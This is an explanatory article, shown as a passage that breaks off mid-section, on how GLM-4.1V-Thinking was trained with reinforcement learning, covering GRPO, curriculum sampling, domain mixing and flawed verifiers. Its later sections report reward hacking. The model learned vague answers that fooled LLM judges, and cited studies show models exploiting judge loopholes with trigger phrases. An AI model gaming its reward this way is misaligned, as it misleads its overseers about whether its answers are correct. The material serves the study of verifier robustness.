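# GLM-4.1V-Thinking: curriculum sampling and the reward system in its reinforcement learning

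## The model, its training stages and the case for training all domains together

GLM-4.1V-Thinking is a vision-language model that takes in images or video together with text and answers in text. It has 9 billion parameters and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, built it with Tsinghua University and released it on 1 July 2025, with weights that anyone can download. The accompanying technical report, *GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) by Hong, Yu, Gu and colleagues, is of interest mainly for its account of reinforcement learning, in which the team trained one model on many kinds of visual task at once. The report also describes a good deal of what went wrong.

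Later versions of the technical report cover larger models too. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-V*, dates the release of GLM-4.5V to 11 August 2025. GLM-4.5V has 106 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active at any one time, and the team trained it in a similar way. The version of the report dated 1 January 2026 also covers GLM-4.6V, which is the same size but can call external tools and take in longer documents. Much of the text carried over between versions, and the experiment on mixing domains, described below, used the original 9-billion-parameter model.

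### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The model consists of a vision encoder that turns an image into numerical features, a small adapter network, and a language model that reads those features along with the text. The team pre-trained all three parts for 120,000 steps on captioned images, web pages and books with their pictures in place, images of text, screenshots, and plain text. They then trained the model for another 10,000 steps with video and longer inputs.

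Hong and colleagues think this stage arguably limits how well the model can perform after later training. As evidence, they compare base models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, on part of MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures. Their base model did significantly better than the best other base model of similar size, which means it could already reach many correct answers, even if not yet reliably.

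Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model to imitate worked examples, each with long reasoning followed by a short answer. The team wanted to teach a consistent style and format for reinforcement learning to build on, not to add knowledge. The format included box tokens, which mark where the final answer begins and ends. Clean examples made the later training more stable. In one experiment, doubling fine-tuning from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raised average scores by about two points, but after reinforcement learning both versions scored nearly the same.

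### How reinforcement learning changes the model

Imitation needs a worked example for every problem. Reinforcement learning can make do with a problem and some way of checking the answer.

In each round, the model receives a prompt, such as a photo of a geometry exercise with a question about the size of an angle. It generates several responses, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. A verifier, which can be a program or another model, compares each final answer with a reference answer and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

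How hard each rollout pushes on the parameters depends on the algorithm. Hong and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in 2024 in their work on the mathematical model DeepSeekMath. GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

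where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage reinforces the rollout, a negative one discourages it, and the size of the number sets how strongly.

A correct rollout has much more influence on the update when few others in its group are correct. If four rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.5 and the (population) standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38.

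If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which implementations avoid by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The time spent generating the eight responses is wasted, because their rewards provide no information about which way to move the parameters. The team designed curriculum sampling, which chooses tasks by their current difficulty for the model, largely to reduce this waste.

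All this requires a reference answer to check against. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the team used it for mathematics and science problems, charts, text recognition, long documents, questions about videos, operating a computer screen, and grounding (locating an object in an image by giving the coordinates of a box around it). The reward can be partial. In text recognition, it falls as the number of character edits separating the model's transcription from the true text increases. In grounding, it is the share of boxes that overlap closely enough with the correct ones.

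Part of the work was finding tasks with answers that could be marked right or wrong. A video can be captioned well in many ways, so captions are hard to mark, but the question of when an event happens in the video has a definite answer. The team also rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in questions, because a model that guesses among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time without understanding anything, and GRPO would reinforce those lucky guesses along with whatever reasoning preceded them.

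For tasks with no single correct answer, such as open-ended writing, the team used a reward model, which is trained to score responses on whether they do what the prompt asked and read fluently. The team classifies this as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same training process used both kinds of reward.

### What the training achieved by the standards of 2025

Reinforcement learning raised the 9-billion-parameter model's scores by up to 7.3 points and GLM-4.5V's by up to 10.6. Hong and colleagues write these gains with a percent sign, but they seem to mean percentage points, since the benchmark scores are mostly percentages.

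At its release, GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored highest among models with under 10 billion parameters on 23 of 28 benchmarks. It also matched or beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model eight times its size, on 18 of them. On MMMU-Pro, a hard set of university-level questions with images, it scored 57.1, against 51.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The comparison slightly favors the smaller model because Qwen2.5-VL-72B answers without a long reasoning phase, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation GLM-4.1V-Thinking uses for each answer.

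These results are now out of date. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop, GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored 14.9. Its successor GLM-5V-Turbo, which Z.ai and Tsinghua describe in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), scored 62.3 in April 2026. The test settings may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The account of how GLM-4.1V-Thinking's training behaves has aged better, starting with the decision to train all domains together.

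### One mixed run against four single-domain runs

Skills such as chart reading and screen operation could reinforce each other when trained in the same run, since nearly all the tasks involve looking at an image and reasoning about it, but they could also compete for the same parameters. In a shared run, a bad verifier in one domain can also damage performance in the others, as the team found when one of its runs collapsed.

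To test this, Hong and colleagues ran reinforcement learning five times, each starting from the checkpoint at the end of supervised fine-tuning. Four runs used a single domain each: STEM problems (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), text recognition and charts, grounding, or screen operation. The fifth mixed all four in the proportions used for the released model. Each single-domain run processed as many samples as that domain contributed to the mixed run. The team evaluated all five models on five groups of benchmarks, one for each training domain and one of general questions about images, which had no matching training set.

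The table gives the change in average score relative to the starting checkpoint.

| Training data | STEM | Text recognition and charts | Grounding | Screen operation | General image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four mixed | +6.6 | +5.2 | +30.1 | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| STEM only | +3.0 | −0.2 | +10.5 | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| Text recognition and charts only | +3.0 | +1.2 | −14.5 | +5.8 | +1.3 |
| Grounding only | −0.5 | −4.6 | +30.4 | +8.1 | −0.4 |
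| Screen operation only | +2.4 | +1.5 | +9.0 | +9.2 | +1.6 |

The mixed run beat every single-domain run on STEM, on text recognition and charts, and on general image questions. In grounding, it roughly matched the run trained only on that domain (30.1 against 30.4). In screen operation, it gained 6.0, less than both the run trained only on that domain, which gained 9.2, and the run trained only on grounding. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that grounding and screen operation may need a more targeted approach.

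Training on one domain often helped in others. In the single-domain rows, 11 of the 16 cells for benchmarks outside the model's training domain show a gain. Training on screen operation helped everywhere, which the team attributes to the task requiring a model to read labels, find buttons and work out what to do next. It helped text recognition and charts slightly more than training on text recognition and charts did (1.5 against 1.2), but with one number per cell and no measure of how much results vary between runs, the difference of 0.3 may well be noise.

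Training on text recognition and charts lowered the model's grounding score by 14.5 points, and training on grounding lowered its score in text recognition and charts by 4.6 points. The team's summary, that training on one domain boosts performance in others, therefore holds as a tendency but fails badly for this pair.

The grounding column is also strange because its numbers are much larger than those in the rest of the table and the headline gain of 7.3 points, which evidently does not cover these benchmarks. Training on STEM problems alone raised grounding by 10.5 points. The starting checkpoint may have been failing at grounding for a fairly shallow reason, such as how it wrote coordinates, which almost any further training could fix or make worse. This is a guess, but if correct, it would be a reason not to read the column as a measure of how well the models see.

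A bigger problem for the case in favour of mixing is that the mixed run trained on as many samples as the four specialists combined, because each specialist saw only its own domain's share. The experiment therefore shows that adding the other domains to a fixed stock of STEM data improves STEM performance. It doesn't show whether mixing is the best use of a fixed training budget, because it didn't include a STEM specialist trained on as many samples as the mixed run.

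A crude check is to add up the four single-domain gains in each column and compare the sum with the mixed run's gain, though gains need not add up like this. For general image questions, the four gains sum to 3.6 and the mixed run gained 3.4, so more training could account for the whole advantage. For STEM, the sum is 7.9 and the mixed run gained 6.6. The exception is text recognition and charts, where the single-domain effects sum to −2.1 but the mixed run gained 5.2. Training on all domains together seems to have prevented the damage done by training on grounding alone, which is probably the best evidence in the table that mixing does more than add samples.

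Screen operation shows the opposite pattern, with a sum of 26.6 against an actual gain of 6.0. The mixed run included all the specialist's data but still finished 3.2 points behind it. Even allowing for diminishing returns, this suggests that the domains interfered with each other.

### Later findings with more than 30 kinds of task

The same developers tried joint training on a larger scale with the successor model, *GLM-5V-Turbo*, running reinforcement learning over more than 30 task categories together. Most scores rose compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning. The gains were 7.7 points on a chart benchmark, 5.6 on a video benchmark and 4.8 on a grounding benchmark. On OSWorld the gain was 4.9 points, which is only a small part of the successor's lead over the 2025 model on that benchmark.

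The developers again found that domains interfere with each other less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where improving one area often worsens another. Joint training was also often steadier in narrow domains, where training on a single task tends to make performance swing up and down. The developers attribute this steadiness, which the 2025 experiment could not have shown, to the wider range of strategies the model is exposed to. They also saw reasoning patterns from one domain appear in others, with measurable benefits.

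In 2025 Hong and colleagues wrote that abilities unrelated to the training domain "can be preserved quite well" during reinforcement learning. But the *GLM-5V-Turbo* team later found that abilities left out of the training mix sometimes declined, especially those least similar to the trained tasks. The team tentatively suggests that the model's capacity and reasoning habits gradually concentrate on whatever the training samples contain.

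If that is right, the choice of training domains affects what the model loses as well as what it gains, so leaving out a domain because it is hard to verify has a downside. The team instead trains on a related task that a verifier can handle. For instance, training the model to turn a picture of an interface into code in a single step can help it with longer coding sessions, which would be much harder to score.

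## How curriculum sampling chooses the training tasks

Under GRPO, a group of rollouts provides no training signal if all of them are correct or all are wrong, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves. In a pilot experiment by Hong and colleagues, the model reached over 90% accuracy on more than half of the prompts after only 200 training steps. Generating rollouts takes most of the training time, so prompts like these waste a lot of it.

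If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and its G rollouts are independent, the chance that all of them get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, point out. Take a group of eight, a size assumed here for illustration. At 90% accuracy the group is all correct about 43% of the time. At 99% the figure is 92%, while at 50% fewer than one group in a hundred is uniform. If the pilot drew its prompts evenly, at least a fifth of its groups would have been wasted by step 200. Larger groups help, but at a price. With 16 rollouts, the 43% falls to about 19%, but each prompt then costs twice as much.

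### Grading prompts and reweighting the tiers

The team's solution, Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Sampling (RLCS), draws on curriculum learning, an older idea of training a model on examples in order of difficulty, usually from easy to hard. RLCS keeps adjusting the difficulty of the training prompts to what the model can currently do, rather than following a fixed order.

In the first step, before training, the team measured pass@k for every sample in the dataset, using several existing vision-language models or earlier checkpoints from its own reinforcement learning. It combined these scores with difficulty ratings from human experts to sort the samples into tiers from very easy to very hard.

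These labels describe how hard a prompt was for other models, so the team also grades prompts during training. Whenever the current model generates rollouts for a prompt, the team records the pass@k result, assigns it to a tier and merges it with the offline label. This should take almost no extra compute, because the verifier has to score those rollouts anyway.

At every iteration, the team adjusts how often it samples each tier, based on the labels and the model's performance in each subcategory of task. It shifts sampling toward prompts of medium difficulty and away from those that are currently too easy or too hard. Suppose the model solves a chart question once in eight attempts early in training, four times in eight a few hundred steps later, and eventually every time. RLCS would sample questions like it rarely at first, then often, then rarely again.

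One possible weakness is that the team regrades prompts from rarely sampled tiers less often, because the model attempts them less often. A prompt could therefore keep its "very hard" label well after the model can solve it. How much this matters depends on how the team merges old and new grades, which Hong and colleagues don't explain.

The team, not RLCS, set each domain's share of the training mix in advance, after pilot runs that measured how difficult each domain was to train, how much the model could improve in it and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) of training it needed. RLCS presumably reweights tasks by difficulty within each domain, because otherwise a domain that the model had mostly mastered would lose its share of the mix.

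### Oversampling to keep the batch full

Even with well-chosen tiers, some groups turn out uniform, and their number varies between iterations. The effective batch size, meaning the number of prompts that influence an update, therefore varies too, which makes training less stable. The team also found that a relatively large batch gives better results in the long run when training mixes many domains.

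Their solution is to generate rollouts for more prompts than they need and keep only some of the groups. If u is the share of groups in the last iteration that were all correct or all wrong, the expansion ratio is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{1-u}$$

Suppose the team wants 512 useful prompts and 60% of the last iteration's groups were uninformative. The ratio is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the team generates rollouts for 2.5 × 512 = 1,280 prompts. If the share stays at 60%, 768 groups are uninformative and 512 are left.

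The team uses an exponential moving average of this ratio instead of its latest value, so that one unusual iteration can't cause a sudden jump in the number of rollouts. This makes the workload predictable, but the batch can run short when the share of uninformative prompts rises. Suppose the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step (an assumed coefficient, because Hong and colleagues don't give theirs) and stood at 2.0 before the ratio of 2.5 came in. The new average is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.05, which means about 1,050 prompts. With 60% of those uninformative, only about 420 are useful, or 92 too few. After ten iterations at the same share, the average would be about 2.33 and the batch would still be about 36 prompts short.

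When there are more useful groups than the batch needs, the team keeps those with the most even split between correct and incorrect rollouts. These groups also change the parameters most. In a group of eight with four correct rollouts, the advantages' absolute values sum to 8, compared with about 5.3 when only one is correct.

Oversampling keeps the batch size steady but doesn't save any rollouts. In the example, the model still generates 768 groups that the team discards. The oversampling ratio rises steeply as the model improves, reaching 5 when 80% of prompts are uninformative and 10 when 90% are. Reweighting the tiers can reduce this waste by selecting fewer uninformative prompts before the model generates any rollouts.

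A few months earlier, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had dealt with the same problem more simply in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, dynamic sampling, discards uniform groups and keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of 512, with 16 rollouts each. Unlike the GLM rule, this always fills the batch. But the number of rounds of drawing can't be known in advance, and each round lasts as long as its slowest rollout. The GLM team fixes the total number of rollouts beforehand, so it can generate them all in parallel and spread the work evenly across machines.

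*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the extra rollouts in dynamic sampling require more computation. Yu and colleagues found that total training time barely changed, partly because the longest responses dominate generation time and partly because the model needed fewer steps. Starting from plain GRPO, they added one technique after another to the training of a 32-billion-parameter language model and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They added dynamic sampling last, and it raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single addition. The gain might have been different if they had added it first, and they report only one score for each setup. The result is still decent evidence that removing uniform groups helps, at least for text-only mathematics.

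### Other training settings

Hong and colleagues list several other settings they found to matter, mostly without figures. Some of these findings agree with *DAPO*, but one contradicts it.

Both teams had trouble with responses that reach the length limit before the model gives an answer. Such a response normally earns a reward of zero, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The GLM team inserts the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, which forces the model to give an answer the verifier can score. This also taught the model to answer after any amount of reasoning, so its thinking time can be limited later. Yu and colleagues first left cut-off responses out of the update, which raised their AIME score from 30 to 36. They later added a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit, which raised the score by another three points.

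Neither team used a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Hong and colleagues report that vision-language models drift from that point faster than text-only models do, but that restricting this drift noticeably limited the model's abilities. They also dropped the entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its word choice, because it led to garbled text and eventually to training collapse. Without these two terms, a uniform group contributes no gradient, which makes oversampling more important.

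Both teams instead loosened a limit in the training algorithm, GRPO, to keep responses varied. The limit restricts how much a single update can change a token's probability. At the usual 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token already at 90% is hardly constrained. Useful but unlikely tokens therefore become more probable only slowly. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, and the GLM team found a similar change useful.

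The GLM team also generated its rollouts with a top-p of 1, so the model could pick any token in its vocabulary. A lower value cuts off the least likely tokens, and some earlier work recommended about 0.9 for stability. The team instead saw more garbled text late in training at lower values. They suspect that a model that never samples rare tokens doesn't learn to use them properly.

The two teams disagree about how to average the training loss. The GLM team averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so a short response counts as much as a long one. They found that this gave similar rewards to averaging over all tokens at once, but steadier training. Yu and colleagues switched from per-response averaging to averaging over all tokens, also for stability, because per-response averaging penalized long stretches of gibberish too weakly. A possible explanation, which neither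 team tested, is that the GLM team mixes domains with responses of very different lengths, so averaging over all tokens would give the domains with the longest responses the most influence.

Hong and colleagues also make two claims about noisy fine-tuning data that are hard to reconcile. When describing fine-tuning, they write that reinforcement learning still works after training on examples with inconsistent formatting or repetitive patterns, though clean data gives steadier training and better final results. In their advice on stability, they warn that a large amount of meaningless reasoning in the same data causes severe instability or even collapse. Both can be true if the kind and amount of noise matter, and they do recommend keeping quality "above a certain threshold", though they don't say where that threshold lies.

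### Does choosing by difficulty speed up training?

Hong and colleagues write that RLCS "significantly accelerates model improvement" and consistently raises performance. The paper and its appendices don't compare a run that used RLCS with one that didn't. They also omit the tier weights, so another team couldn't reproduce the method exactly. The gains of up to 7.3 points from reinforcement learning reflect the whole procedure, including the data, the verifiers and all the settings above. Later studies of similar methods give a better idea of what to expect from RLCS, although they used text-only mathematics problems and different selection rules.

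Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small language model, called the Selector, to predict how much the rewards for a question will vary between rollouts. For a question that the model solves with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The size of the GRPO update is proportional to this standard deviation multiplied by other terms. They present this as a simplified intuition, since those other terms also depend on the question.

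The Selector scores a random set of candidate questions, and training usually uses the one with the highest predicted variation. Occasionally, it uses a randomly chosen candidate instead to keep the coverage broad. The Selector keeps learning from the latest rollouts. Unlike dynamic sampling, this method avoids most of the computation spent on useless groups, and it also works for questions with no earlier rollouts.

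*Goldilocks RL* tests its method on OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of over three million problems, with five models and groups of 16 rollouts. It compares the method with plain GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), an earlier method that predicts the model's chance of solving each question and picks questions where that chance is close to a target. The table shows accuracy in percent after the same number of training steps, and how many fewer steps the *Goldilocks RL* method needed to match the final accuracy of plain GRPO.

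| Model | Plain GRPO | PCL | *Goldilocks RL* | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 49% |

The comparison is fair on hardware because the batch size was cut by an eighth to compensate for the Selector occupying one of eight processors. For Qwen2.5-7B, elapsed time and the number of generated tokens also fell. These large gains make the claim about RLCS plausible.

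However, PCL also targets questions of intermediate difficulty, and it did worse than plain GRPO on four of the five models. A rival team tuned PCL for this comparison, and PCL's developers might have tuned it better. Even so, the result suggests that targeting intermediate difficulty doesn't guarantee an improvement, and that much depends on how well the method predicts difficulty.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether problems of medium difficulty are the right target. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Their "fixed-medium" scheme updated the model using only problems that it currently solved three to five times out of eight. A "staged" scheme began with problems the model solved five to seven times out of eight and moved to a harder band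 whenever progress stalled. The fourth band covered two to four correct answers, and the fifth covered one to three. A third scheme graded all problems once, before training, and presented them from easy to hard.

| Training scheme | Test accuracy (%), mean and standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4 ± 0.3 |
| Easy to hard, graded once | 65.2 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed-medium | 64.5 ± 0.2 |
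| Staged, best point in fourth band | 65.9 ± 0.8 |
| Staged, after 100 updates in fifth band | 64.1 ± 0.5 |

The fixed-medium scheme did no better than plain GRPO. This matters for RLCS because it also focuses on prompts that are moderately difficult for the current model, though it samples easy and hard prompts less often rather than excluding them. Li and colleagues compared the best accuracy each scheme reached, not how fast it got there, so their table would not show whether a scheme sped up training.

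The size of the dataset may explain some of the difference from *Goldilocks RL*. GSM8K has only 7,473 training problems, and the model could already solve about two thirds of them on average. A selective method soon uses up the useful ones, which matters much less with three million problems. The GLM team used large volumes of data across many domains, so its setting is probably closer to that of *Goldilocks RL*.

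Moving to moderately harder problems helped in all three runs, and the fourth band beat the fixed-medium scheme by 1.0 to 2.1 points. This comparison is conservative because Li and colleagues used the fixed-medium scheme's best test score at any point but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test set. The fifth band then lowered accuracy in every run, by 1.3 to 2.2 points, and they conclude that a curriculum can become too hard.

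That may be right, but their own data suggest that some of the decline in the fifth band may come from training for too long. In two of the three runs, staying in the fourth band for another 100 updates lowered accuracy on that band's monitoring problems by about 9 and 12 points. The fixed-medium runs also lost accuracy after their peaks, with no change in difficulty. Very hard prompts do carry a separate risk when the verifier is unreliable, because a single wrong answer that it accepts gets the same large advantage as a single correct one.

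The study also tested the assumption behind regrading prompts during training. Of 270 tracked problems that began in the medium band, only 56 were still in it at the end. Some of this movement is noise, since each estimate rests on 32 responses, but the original grades were clearly out of date. Late in the easy-to-hard runs, the model had a 56% success rate on problems whose original grades predicted 40%. The scheme using these outdated grades still finished only 0.7 points behind the staged one. In two of the three runs, the gap was less than 0.4 points, which is at most about five of the 1,319 test problems. Keeping the grades up to date, which RLCS does at every iteration, may matter less than how the curriculum uses them.

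## What happened when verifiers were flawed

Hong and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning run across several domains that made the model worse at science. The team had carefully tuned the verifier for STEM problems, but not the verifiers for two catch-all domains, which covered other questions about a single image and other questions about several images.

In the single-image domain, the model adjusted its outputs in ways that raised the reward without making its answers more accurate. The team calls this reward noise. In the multi-image domain, the model learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier, which the team calls reward hacking. After step 150, the STEM reward stopped growing and the overall score on multimodal benchmarks declined. Scores fell sharply on three STEM-related benchmarks: MathVista, MMMU (university-level questions with images) and AI2D (questions about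 science diagrams). The team plots these changes but doesn't give numbers for them in the text.

The term "reward noise" is a little misleading. Noise usually means random errors, and a model can't raise its reward by exploiting errors that are unrelated to its outputs. The single-image verifier probably favored some feature of the responses, which may have been harmless. For example, if the verifier had been rejecting correct answers because of their format, the model could have raised its reward by changing the format, with no change in accuracy.

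The STEM results are also puzzling. If the model had become much worse at STEM and the STEM verifier was accurate, the STEM reward should have fallen, not just stopped growing. Curriculum sampling might explain why it didn't fall, if the team used it in this run, because it would have shifted training toward easier prompts as the model got worse, while the benchmark questions stayed the same.

### How a vague answer earns a reward

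The team's examples of reward hacking come from separate pilot experiments. After more than 500 training iterations, the model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". It gave "a velocity very close to the speed of light" as the speed in a relativity problem. Both answers fooled some LLM judges.

Hong and colleagues don't explain why, but it's easy to see how it could happen. Suppose the image shows seven bottles. The judge doesn't count them; it only compares the model's answer with the reference answer, 7. The vague answer doesn't contradict the reference, since seven lies between 0 and 10, and it also includes a claim to be correct. If the judge is instructed to check whether the two answers agree, rather than whether they give the same number, accepting the vague answer is defensible. The same would be true of the relativity answer if the reference were 99.5%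 of the speed of light.

Some judges accept much less than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites tests in which the responses contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. These responses raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

If the verifier accepts a vague answer even once, GRPO can train the model to give vague answers more often. Suppose the model miscounts the objects in a cluttered picture in seven rollouts and gives a vague answer in the eighth. Only the vague answer earns a reward, so it gets a large advantage, about +2.65. The update makes the vague wording more likely, probably on other counting questions too, because the same parameters produce all the answers.

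Later, perhaps seven of the eight rollouts are vague. Each gets an advantage of +0.38, and the one miscount gets −2.65. A correct count would earn no more than a vague answer, and by counting the model risks an error that it avoids by being vague. Once all eight are vague, nothing on that prompt pushes the model back toward counting, and the team's method has no KL penalty that would.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this feedback mathematically, assuming very small training steps and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. As wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers, they contribute more to the update, which favors further growth in their share. The reward can rise throughout, even if fewer responses are correct. For example, if the verifier goes from accepting 60% of responses to accepting 70%, while the share of accepted responses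 that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%, correct responses fall from 54% to 49% of the total.

They also prove that the prompts, responses and rewards recorded during training can't reveal the problem alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Finding the problem requires outside knowledge of what is correct, which came from the benchmarks in the collapsed run and presumably from a person reading the answers in the pilots.

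### Random errors and exploitable errors

Hong and colleagues contrast their experience with reports that random or imperfect feedback can still improve a model. They cite Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), who trained the text-only model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that did not depend on whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers.

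This result doesn't generalize well. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Qwen may have already seen the MATH-500 problems. When researchers gave it 60% of each problem's text, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested several kinds of false reward: a coin flip, the correct reward reversed, and a reward for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect of false rewards to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and that this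 happens through the limit on how far each update can move a token's probability. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Whatever the explanation, the finding doesn't contradict the GLM team's experience, because a model can learn to write answers that a lenient judge accepts but can't learn to influence a reward decided by a coin flip.

Simple algebra shows why random errors usually do limited damage. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If r* is the true reward, 1 or 0, the average reward given is

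$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the first term and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as J is positive, correct answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average, so the model should learn in the right direction, but more slowly.

Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi report, tested this by reversing the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was 0.4, so the formula isn't a guarantee. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

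Errors that depend on the response can be far more destructive. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small text-only models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It started from a perfect verifier and added one flaw at a time. In two experiments, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word.

With an accurate verifier, the model ended at 85.6% accuracy. It ended at 64.3% when the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, and at 0.6% when the word "python" did.

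The model's behavior explains the difference. In the first case, it wrote "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. The word alone earned the full reward, so the reward could not drive further improvement. In the second case, it wrote Python-like code and made up the output, so every reward reinforced a method that produced wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain a given trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers led to collapse, while common phrases that tended to appear with right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers usually faded out before they did harm.

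A verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the model would perform after training. In another experiment, the verifier accepted answers that were close to the correct one. Accuracy stopped improving early, because by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every response. The accepted range was then halved so that it lay on only one side of the correct answer. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

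Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

By this measure, the GLM model's vague answers resemble "python" more than "Certainly", because a response that says "a correct number between 0 and 10" doesn't give the count. Such answers were presumably rare at first, which may be why they appeared only after more than 500 iterations. But the experiments with rare phrases suggest that the vague answers should have faded out, unless there were many questions on which the model had few other ways to earn a reward.

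### Which flaw the model exploits first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit. They multiplied the share of the model's responses that show a pattern by the share of those responses that the judge accepts, and called the result exposure. If a model produces a pattern in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it half the time, a training step with 256 responses contains about five rewarded examples. If the model produces a pattern in only 0.3% of responses, the same step contains fewer than one rewarded example on average, even if the judge accepts the pattern 90% of the time.

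The 36 main runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text-only model on mathematics, with seven LLM judges providing the reward. The 14 patterns tracked included a lone bracket, "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer was correct. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that first pattern in only six of the 12.

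A more accurate judge wasn't necessarily harder to exploit. The model exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though that judge was right 97.9% of the time on the model's ordinary answers. It exploited another judge, which was right 93.3% of the time, in one of three runs, because that judge accepted the empty patterns less often.

All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, led to exploitation. If the judge accepts a share q of the rollouts in a group, an accepted rollout's advantage is proportional to

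$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 65% to easy ones. A response that tricked the judge therefore received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

The prediction covers only the first flaw that the model exploits. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns during fine-tuning, because the model almost never produced them on its own. Without planting, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The GLM model apparently exploited flaws without planted patterns, although it trained for longer and on a much wider range of questions.

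### Consequences for curriculum sampling

These results suggest two ways in which a flawed verifier could interfere with RLCS. Both are inferences, not findings from an experiment.

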